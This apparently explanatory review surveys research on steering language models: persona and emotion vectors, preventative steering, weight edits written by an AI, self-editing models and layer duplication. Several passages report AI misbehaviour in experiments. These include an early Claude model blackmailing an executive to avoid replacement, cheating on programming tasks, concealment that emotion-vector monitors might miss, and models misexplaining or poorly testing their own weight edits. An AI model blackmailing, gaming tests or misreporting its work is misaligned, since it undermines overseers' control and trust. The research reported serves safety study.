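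A trained steering method can produce stronger traits than simply subtracting averages. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at strengths that keep coherence at 80 out of 100. Subtracting averages gave an average trait score of 49.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, while a method trained to imitate the effect of a prompt gave 99.1 and 87.2.

Persona vectors form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, which is another case of quite different directions having similar effects. The traits developed at different rates, with the evil vector reaching its full effect early and the humour vector having barely any effect even at the end.

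### Two ways to remove a trait

To test whether they could remove traits, Chen, Arditi and colleagues first created them by fine-tuning models on data such as wrong answers to maths questions. This training made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination, much as in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

One remedy is to subtract the persona vector from the activations whenever the finished model runs. This reversed the changes in character but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. A second remedy, preventative steering, adds the vector only during fine-tuning, steering the model towards a trait such as evil to keep it from acquiring that trait. This limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

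A simplified calculation helps to explain why it works. Suppose that a model can fit the bad examples only if its activations move 4 units along the persona vector:

ordinary fine-tuning: the weights learn a shift of 4, so the finished model is at +4

fine-tuning with a push of 3: the weights learn a shift of 1, so without the push the finished model is at +1

Training changes the weights only where this reduces the loss. Pushing the activations toward the trait during training already makes the bad answers more probable, so changing the weights in the same way reduces the loss less. The finished model needs no further intervention, whereas a developer who removes the trait after training has to keep altering the activations at every token.

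Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two remedies on a more ordinary task. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training, each in 20 question-and-answer versions, which made it hallucinate more. They suggest that new and invented facts are similar to the model, so training it to state new facts also encourages it to state invented ones. They then set each remedy to the strength that returned hallucination to its original level of about 20 out of 100.

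| Version of the model | Steering strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | – | 93% |
| Steered after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 37% |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% |

Steering after training removed most of the new knowledge along with the hallucinations and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering did not lower MMLU scores, but it reduced scores on the new facts by 14 points, so suppressing hallucinations still impaired the learning of facts.

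The calculation above also predicts a side effect. If the training examples require no shift, the weights should learn a shift of −3 to cancel a push of 3, and the finished model should show less of the trait than it did originally. Chen and Arditi's results fit this prediction. When they applied preventative steering to harmless medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, again with almost no change in MMLU. Evil was already near zero and stayed there.

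### Changes in refusal that MMLU misses

MMLU measures knowledge, so it cannot show whether preventative steering affects safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the two original models and a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed.

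| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 0 → 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points over any range of steering strengths, so these usual checks would not have revealed the change in refusal. Refusal improved, probably because the fine-tuning had weakened it and the steering prevented some of that damage. The two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25 to 43% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, a different benchmark.

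For sycophancy, the effects on safety were smaller and the benchmarks gave conflicting results. In Llama, successful harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the small differences may be noise.

Preventative steering also reduced hallucination much less in Tang and colleagues' experiments than in Chen and Arditi's. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, and the two groups used different training data.

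### Predicting the change before training

Persona vectors can also help a developer to decide which data to train on. For a question x with training answer y, the researchers let the original model write its own answer y′. They then compare the two answers' average activations h along the vector, scaled to length 1:

projection difference = [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v

A positive difference means that the training answer lies further towards the trait than the model's own answer. The average difference over a data set is a forecast of how training on it will change the trait.

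Anthropic reports that this forecast did well at identifying the traits each of the researchers' data sets would produce. They also tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, where most problems are less obvious. Models trained on the conversations with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on those with the lowest differences usually showed less of it. The pattern held even after another language model had filtered out the answers that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were hard to spot by reading, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

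This is a real test of prediction, since the researchers calculated the forecast before training. But ranking the extremes of a large collection is easier than predicting how much an ordinary data set will change a model. Like the toxic persona feature, the forecast also works only for a trait the developer already has in mind. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a method that starts from the data set instead of a trait vector. It summarises the data set by the activations the data produce in the original model. It then adds this summary to the activations on test questions, in effect using steering to simulate fine-tuning, and measures whether unwanted behaviour becomes more probable.

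In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on a larger scale, with forecasters that read the training data instead of measuring activations. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given data set will significantly increase a failure such as deception. It covers 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of failure. The test questions concern the five most capable models and data sets that the forecasters had not seen.

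Strong language models were surprisingly poor at predicting whether a failure would appear after training. On a version of the test in which half the failures occurred, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, both close to chance. The best forecaster reached 69.7%. It uses a language model to search the data for harmful patterns, then a simple statistical formula to combine the model's ratings with how often each failure occurred in earlier training runs and how the model being trained behaved beforehand. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, this forecaster assigns the first a higher probability about 80% of the time.

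The formula relied mostly on a rating of the data set's strongest harmful tendency, whichever failure it was predicting. This fits the earlier finding that narrow training often has broad effects, but it means the forecaster is better at recognising dangerous data than at predicting exactly what will go wrong. The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. Removing the flagged examples from a real chat data set usually improved the answers to such questions, but made little difference in an audit based on open-ended conversations.

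### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Fierro and Roger apply the idea behind persona vectors to weights in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They prompt a model to answer simple questions with a certain trait, such as sycophancy, and then with its opposite. They remove the prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₊ for the copy trained towards the trait and θ₋ for the copy trained against it, the direction is the difference between the two weight changes:

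w = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

The edited model has weights θ₀ + kw. A positive k adds the trait and a negative k removes it. As with activations, the subtraction cancels what the two copies share, such as the usual length of the answers. Fierro and Roger call the method contrastive weight steering.

The effect of this weight edit depends on the input, as with the LoRA edits in the misalignment experiments, whereas a steering vector adds the same thing to the model's activations every time. A weight edit can therefore strongly change the response to a request for an opinion but barely affect the response to an arithmetic problem. This may be why weight steering often generalized better to new situations.

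On tests of sycophancy that differed from the training questions, persona vectors had a weak effect and tended to change the tone of an answer more than its content. Weight steering also changed the content, and had a larger effect before general ability declined. The persona vector for evil generalized less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. When the model reasoned before choosing, activation steering also led to more final answers that contradicted the reasoning than weight steering did.

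A third experiment began with a model that had learned from maths training never to refuse. Fierro and Roger wanted it to refuse harmful questions again, even when they looked like school maths problems. Weight steering achieved this, but activation steering did not. Adding refusals to the training data also generalised surprisingly well, so weight steering's advantage over ordinary training is much less clear than its advantage over persona vectors. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests, and they did not compare their method with preventative steering, which would be a more demanding comparison.

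The weight direction can also help detect misalignment. Fierro and Roger calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the weight change from a new round of fine-tuning. With a few exceptions, similarity to the "evil" direction distinguished emergently misaligned models from controls, and this didn't require finding a question that provoked bad behaviour. Unlike the projection difference, this method requires some training first.

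The gap between tone and content matters for other traits too. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models during questionnaires about risk and during risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported and what they did. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore leave its decisions almost unchanged.

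### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of the models discussed so far are small and open, but in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues studied a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then computed a vector for each emotion from the model's activations as it processed the stories. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell. These results don't establish whether the model feels anything.

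In one test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering it towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

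The effects did not always increase with steering strength. Moderate "angry" steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail score alone would therefore make the stronger setting look safer. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, though a developer might well want to reduce nervousness because it is unpleasant.

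The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Again, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Steering away from "calm" increased cheating as much as steering towards "desperate" did, but it also produced outbursts in capital letters, while the reasoning under "desperate" steering sometimes read as composed and methodical.

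Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that these vectors capture emotions. According to Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them. A vector for perfectionism, which is not an emotion, had the same effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or a clear path ahead, and that the emotion vectors only partly overlap with these. To test this, Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed its actions. If these vectors show little change while SAE features for concealment are active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

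Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found emotion vectors in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with an arrangement similar to Claude's. The main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The axis was clearest in Gemma's earlier layers and faded later, whereas in Apertus it appeared only in the second half of the network. The researchers did not steer either model.

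*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models towards target emotions, and the target emotion's reading moved in the expected direction in all of them. The size of the effect was harder to predict. At similar strengths, steering towards "calm" raised the reading by 17 in one model and by 2,733 in another. Differences in how unevenly the models' activations are spread explain much of this gap.

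### More traits and larger models

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole. This pattern is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Still, developers have little reason to expect a persona vector to make an already helpful model much more helpful.

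Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two vectors at once, at the highest strength they used, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell well below the level they had reached alone in 40. In all 40 of those failures, each trait had responded well to steering on its own, so vectors that work separately may not work together.

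The method sometimes fails because the model refuses to write the examples that are averaged to make the vector. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples when the instructions mentioned evil, so Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised the evil score to 61.6 at the best setting, but the answers varied enormously. In some, the model began reasoning towards something harmful, then returned to its safety rules.

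Even a vector that works may not have a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards one task when used separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt deliberately looked for such vectors, so persona vectors may not have these problems. But his results mean it isn't safe to assume that doubling a vector's strength doubles the trait, or that adding two vectors combines their effects.

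*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used the largest open models in these studies, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It computed vectors for 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant, and the roles' positions on this axis had correlations above 0.92 between models. Finer distinctions did not carry over well, since the third most important axis in Gemma had almost nothing in common with the third in the other two models.

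Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in ordinary assistant answers minus the average over the roles. Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity, and steering further often made their responses mystical or theatrical. Long emotional conversations could also move a model away from the assistant without steering. In one, Llama drifted from its usual character and eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

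To prevent such drift, they used activation capping, which intervenes only when the reading along the axis falls too low. For an axis v of length 1 and a minimum reading τ:

if v·h < τ, then h′ = h + (τ − v·h) v

otherwise, h′ = h

Ordinary answers mostly stay above the minimum, so capping rarely changes them. It reduced harmful and bizarre answers without lowering the models' general abilities, and is one of the more successful attempts to control character in a larger model. But the right minimum depends on the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the minimums calibrated in English for Qwen 3 32B do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary answers in a language already fall below the English minimum, capping would change the model's normal behaviour as well as its drift.

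## Raising a small model's maths score by editing 0.016% of its weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported a sixfold rise in a small model's maths score after an edit to 131,072 of its weights, with no training. Mathematical skill seems harder to change with a small edit than generosity or sycophancy, because it depends on knowledge and method as well as inclination. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the edit. In their method, which they call weight-space programming, a language model investigates a network, chooses which weights to change and writes the new values itself.

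The edited model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 0.8 billion weights. It has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and its documentation warns that it tends to get stuck in loops in this mode. Takehi and colleagues tested it with thinking on and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results from their documentation:

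| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra had practice problems and a Python session with Qwen's weights loaded, and could use up to 50 forward passes, each on a whole batch of problems or texts. The work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting during a service outage.

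### How the edit works

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructs the edit from the complete logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and the same reasoning stuck in a loop. It took the usual difference between Qwen's average activations on the two kinds of text at one layer, then scaled it to length 1 to get the loop direction u.

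Astra then changed the last matrix W of the MLP in two layers, 15 and 19. This matrix has 3,584 columns, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. For every token, the MLP adds a weighted sum of the columns to the residual stream:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

The activations h set how much of each column goes in. The projection uᵀw is the amount of the loop direction that a column w contributes per unit of activation. Astra replaced each column it had chosen with:

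w′ = w − α(uᵀw)u

The edit changes a column's component along u from a to a − αa and leaves the rest of the column the same. At α = 1 the new component is zero, so the column no longer contributes to the loop direction. At α = 6 it is −5a, so a column that used to add 0.1 of the loop direction now subtracts 0.5.

Astra tried several versions on fresh batches of practice problems:

| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy |
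|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

When Astra used a random direction instead of u, accuracy was only 12.5%, so the improvement did not come from simply disturbing the two layers. The final version edited the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to the loop direction on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covered 64 × 2 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

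Astra found u in 15 minutes but took about eight hours to choose the columns and α. Astra could tell from the loop direction roughly what to change, but had to test edits to find out how much to change it. Other searches also relied on testing. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, another study of the method, includes the log of a search in which the first edit to a column was harmful and a later one raised the score from 6 to 20 out of 48.

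It is unclear how often the search would succeed if someone repeated it. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), a review of the evidence, criticises the Qwen result mainly because Astra had only one run at each budget. With 10 forward passes instead of 50, Astra's edit scored 12.3% on MATH-500, and with 25 it scored 14.1%. On IFEval, the edit made with 25 passes scored 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% for the edit made with 10.

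### Steering stored in the weights

Takehi and colleagues present the edit as a sign that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. Several critics replied that Astra had used a familiar technique. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a competent researcher would have done the same, starting with a steering direction for looping. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the announcement mixes different methods. Astra read raw weights without tools in some experiments, but only in networks with at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote programs and ran the model.

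Another experiment concerned a trait, sycophancy. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small Gemma models and asked which model in each pair was sycophantic. Using only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right about all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, make the connection to steering exact. Every edited column changes by a multiple of u. If v is the list of those multiples, with zeros for the columns Astra left alone, the edit adds the following to the MLP's output:

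ΔW h = (v·h) u

The edit steers along u with a strength that depends on the input, as the smallest LoRA edits in the misalignment experiments do. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) measured the original contribution of the 64 columns in layer 15 along u, which averaged 0.098 in looping text and 0.063 in text that finished. The edit changes each contribution by −6 times its original size, adding about −0.59 in looping text and −0.38 in text that finishes, so it pushes harder against looping when Qwen is looping.

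The edit is just as useful despite the equivalence, which also made it easier to improve. Wang and colleagues kept u but trained the vector that sets the strength, and their version worked better than Astra's.

Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, a standard calculation that minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints. He labelled tokens from Qwen's answers as looping or productive and looked for the v with the smallest total size that met two conditions:

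v·h ≤ −δ for looping tokens

|v·h| ≤ ε for productive tokens

The first condition demands a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second allows a push of at most ε on productive text. No v met every constraint, so the program penalised violations instead of forbidding them. Minimising the total size of v also sets most of its entries to zero, which selects the columns automatically. Barry kept eight columns per layer and tested the result on new problems:

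| Edit | Changed weights | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Astra's count is slightly below 131,072 because rounding left some of the edited weights unchanged. The linear program matched Astra with an eighth of the changes, but both of Barry's versions used the layers Astra had found. His automatic direction, which came from Qwen's own answers, did slightly worse on maths than Astra's. Wang and colleagues also found that short written examples gave a better direction than Qwen's real answers. Astra's main contributions were therefore finding the layers and writing good examples.

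### An edit of 140 weights

Takehi and colleagues didn't compare Astra's edit with ordinary training on an equally small number of weights, so Syed did. Syed collected correct answers that Qwen had written with thinking off, rewrote them in the format of thinking mode, and trained only the weights where the training signal for a change was strongest. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0%. Syed's settings and scoring differed from the MIT group's, so the starting score also differs. Fifty training examples were enough for an edit of 1,398 weights.

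The choice of weights mattered only when the edit changed few of them. With 1,398 weights, Syed's method scored 42.9% and random positions scored 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions scored 43.4%, about as well as chosen ones. An edit can therefore change a tiny share of the weights without being precise. However, Astra's changes all lay along one direction, so it had much less freedom than if it had changed each weight independently.

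Syed's edit also turned out to be steering. Training mainly changed four weight columns in the first three layers, and the activations these columns multiply hardly vary from token to token. If such an activation always stays near a value μ, changing its column by Δ adds nearly the same vector, μΔ, at every token. This acts as a bias, which Qwen's layers otherwise lack. To check this, Syed trained an edit limited to the four columns, calculated the three constant vectors it produced (one per layer), and added them to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the three vectors scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7% and the original 11.5%.

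Testing the parts of the 1,398-weight edit separately would have badly underestimated their combined effect, as with the generosity features in Llama. The changes inside the four columns alone let Qwen finish about 60 of 500 answers, and the remaining changes alone let it finish about 65. Together, they let it finish about 340.

### The same score without an edit

The simplest objection to the sixfold gain is that Qwen could already get a similar score with thinking switched off, its default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model, with thinking off, scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how answers are counted. Only 6 of its 2,000 answers hit the token limit, compared with about 1,860 with thinking on.

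Takehi and colleagues reply that they chose a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off does not repair the weights. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of whether Astra could repair a fault. But the experiment does not support headlines that the model became six times better at maths, because according to the announcement, the edit lets Qwen finish answers it could already work out.

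The edit slightly reduced performance with thinking off. In one replication, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the original on MATH-500, 1.4 lower on GSM8K and 1.7 lower on IFEval. Syed also found a lower score on MATH-500 (37.2% against 41.0%), but slightly higher scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test. Some of these small differences may be noise. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) criticises the original work for judging edits only by their effect on the intended behaviour, and also scores side effects. Such checks are needed because current models still lack the precision to edit large language models without severe side effects, according to *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI editors.

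Syed then tested both edits with the MIT group's settings and counted an answer only if the model finished it correctly within the token limit:

| Version | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Syed's edit, 1,398 weights | 39.5% | 45.7% |

A developer would prefer Syed's edit under a short token limit and Astra's under a long one. Astra's version was usually right if it finished, but its median answer was 23,000 tokens long. Syed's version finished more often but made more mistakes.

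Adding Syed's larger edit of 139,750 weights to Astra's made Qwen stop too early, and it scored 49.7% at the longer limit. With the same combination, it scored 62.2% at half strength and 59.8% at quarter strength. Neither edit's separate score would have predicted this pattern. Syed used MATH-500 itself to choose among the three strengths, so 62.2% is probably a little too high, but both weaker combinations clearly beat Astra's edit alone.

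Syed's fix was also less general than Astra's. The 139,750-weight edit raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test it was not trained on, from 13.6% to 56.1%. But on HumanEval, the model finished its thinking on only 36 problems, down from 61.

### A model that edits itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could edit itself, whereas in the MIT experiment a powerful model edited a much weaker one. The test used four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each model received its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, a Python session and 20 forward passes. The software blocked training, so every new weight value had to come from code the model wrote. Each model could also compare its edited and original versions on the same problems.

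In one set of eight sessions with the 27-billion-weight model, a program tested each finished edit on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. Fan and colleagues evaluated the submitted edits on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. Two of the edits raised accuracy significantly above the original model's 57.2%, one by 4.0 points and the other by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

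That edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. The setting helps control how quickly the summary fades. With the edit, fewer answers hit the token limit. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times. Faster fading may weaken such loops because the model's own repetitions have less influence on what it writes next, though Fan and colleagues did not establish this.

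They say the model keeps improving over the eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights. The third submitted edit replaced the earlier ones rather than building on them, so the experiment does not show that improvements accumulate.

In a separate session, the model used the same formula as Astra, but with α = 0.05 instead of 6. It found a direction that separated 20 finished answers from 20 that ran out of tokens, and removed 5% of that direction from two matrices in layer 8. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Its earlier edits to later layers had made its answers worse, even though the difference between the two kinds of answers was larger there, so the size of the difference was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

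Fan and colleagues also asked the model to repair a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. After several failed attempts, it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median weight. In the damaged matrix, the largest was 1,397 times the median. Its repair limited weights to 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others.

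| Version | Accuracy on unseen maths problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Full repair, 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| Repair to the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |

The diagnosis was correct, but the unnecessary changes to the other matrices lowered the score by 22 points. The full repair also raised the copy's accuracy on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the original model's score. This is good evidence that the repair fixed a general fault, although the fault was unusually easy to recognise once the model compared the right numbers.

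The smaller models did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, kept adding edits while its tests showed it could no longer solve anything, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy.

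Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to improve themselves emerges with scale. The 27-billion-weight model did make better use of its tests, but each smaller model had only one session to work on its own weights, and smaller models might do better with other tools. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model that scored 11.8% on GSM8K and 7.0% on MATH-500 edited itself and reached 61.0% and 24.7%. One of its successful edits changed only 16 numbers, which set how quickly information about earlier text fades in parts of the first layer.

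An edit can also succeed when the explanation for it is wrong. The edit behind the 61.0% score used an average the model had just calculated, but the model explained the edit as undoing a scaling by that number. A developer can see exactly which weights such a model changed but cannot rely on its account of why the change works.

### Releasing an ability or adding one

The edits raised Qwen's maths score mostly by releasing an ability it already had, rather than by adding a new one. The unedited model scored about as well with thinking off. Syed also looked at answers that the edited model had finished, and found that the original would nearly always have stopped at the same point, so its difficulty was in reaching that point.

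The size of Syed's smallest edit supports this interpretation. Its 140 changed weights, with their positions and new values, fit in less than a kilobyte. That is enough to switch a behaviour on or off, but it is very unlikely to contain the knowledge needed to raise a competition maths score from 15% to 39%.

Takehi and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that seldom loops. Editing raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. They conclude that editing can remove an obstacle but cannot add an ability the model lacks. The result fits that conclusion, but Gemma is a third of Qwen's size, and the search may have missed a useful edit. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) has a better design for separating the two explanations because it tests one small vision-language model on tasks that the model fails for different reasons. For example, the model has little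 ability in Arabic, but on long documents it often loops.

Studies of ordinary steering have found similar results. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) automated the construction of steering vectors and tested them on 18 tasks with three open models. Steering reliably improved performance on behavioural tasks, such as those on bias and morality, but not on tasks that depend on intelligence. A model that does not know how to solve a problem may have no direction that would steer it to the answer.

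Steering can still raise maths scores a great deal when a model has the skills but does not use them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues steered base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to reason. They used vectors for steps such as checking earlier work, and a model trained to reason determined when to apply each one. On GSM8K and MATH-500, this closed up to 91% of the gap between the two kinds of model while steering only 12% of the tokens. The base models evidently had many of the skills already, although the trained model's timing also helped substantially.

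Even training may raise a score mainly by drawing out abilities the model already has. Syed cites an experiment where rewarding a Qwen maths model at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from making existing behaviour more frequent.

Weight edits can also teach a model a small task, but often by using an ability it already has. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), editors usually wrote into the weights the same kind of vector that a model forms when it sees examples of a task in its prompt. The edits matched fine-tuning, partly because the editors already knew a lot about the tasks. They worked on reworded questions only if the editor knew in advance that the test would include those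 rewordings.

Writing a network's weights directly can sometimes create an ability. In another of the MIT group's experiments, Astra wrote small networks from scratch to play simple video games. Its network for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, averaged 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network the researchers had trained. Astra worked out a rule for predicting where the ball would land and translated it into weights. This worked because Astra could state a successful strategy and control the entire network. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for general mathematical skill, and anyone editing a trained language model must also avoid disrupting everything else the model does.

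Syed's best combination of edits is harder to classify. It scored 62.2%, well above the 44 to 52% the original model scored with thinking off, so the edits did more than reproduce the default setting. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and that the added edit makes the model stop once it is done. Alternatively, the original model may already have been capable of long reasoning that was just as good, but rarely finished it. To tell which is true, a researcher could run the unedited model on each problem hundreds of times, with thinking on and off, and check whether the edited model solves any problems that the original never does.

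## Running a model's middle layers twice

The interventions described so far changed a model's weights or activations but almost always kept its layers in the same order. Layer duplication keeps all the weights and runs some of the layers twice. It is an architectural change in the strict sense and needs no training.

Take a model with six layers, and write L₃(h) for the output of layer 3 when its input is h. The ordinary forward pass is:

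h₆ = L₆(L₅(L₄(L₃(L₂(L₁(h₀))))))

If layers 3 and 4 run twice, it becomes:

h₆ = L₆(L₅(L₄(L₃(L₄(L₃(L₂(L₁(h₀))))))))

When a six-layer model runs layers 3 and 4 twice, layer 3 receives the output of layer 4 on its second run, which never happened in training. Layer 3 may still work, because all layers read from the same residual stream and add to it. The second run can reuse the stored weights, so the model needn't take up more disk space, but each token passes through eight layers instead of six. Running m of a model's N layers twice multiplies the computation per token by about (N + m)/N.

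### A leaderboard win and its follow-up

Ng (2026) describes in *LLM Neuroanatomy* how he reached first place in mid-2024 on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on six benchmarks. He ran seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice, without changing any weights. To choose the layers, he varied where the repeated block started and ended, and tested each version on hard arithmetic and on EQ-Bench, which measures how well a model judges emotions in social situations. He didn't use the leaderboard's benchmarks to choose the block, so the result is good evidence that the gain carried over to other tasks.

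Repeating a single layer almost never helped. Ng concluded that the middle layers form "circuits", groups of layers that have to run as a whole.

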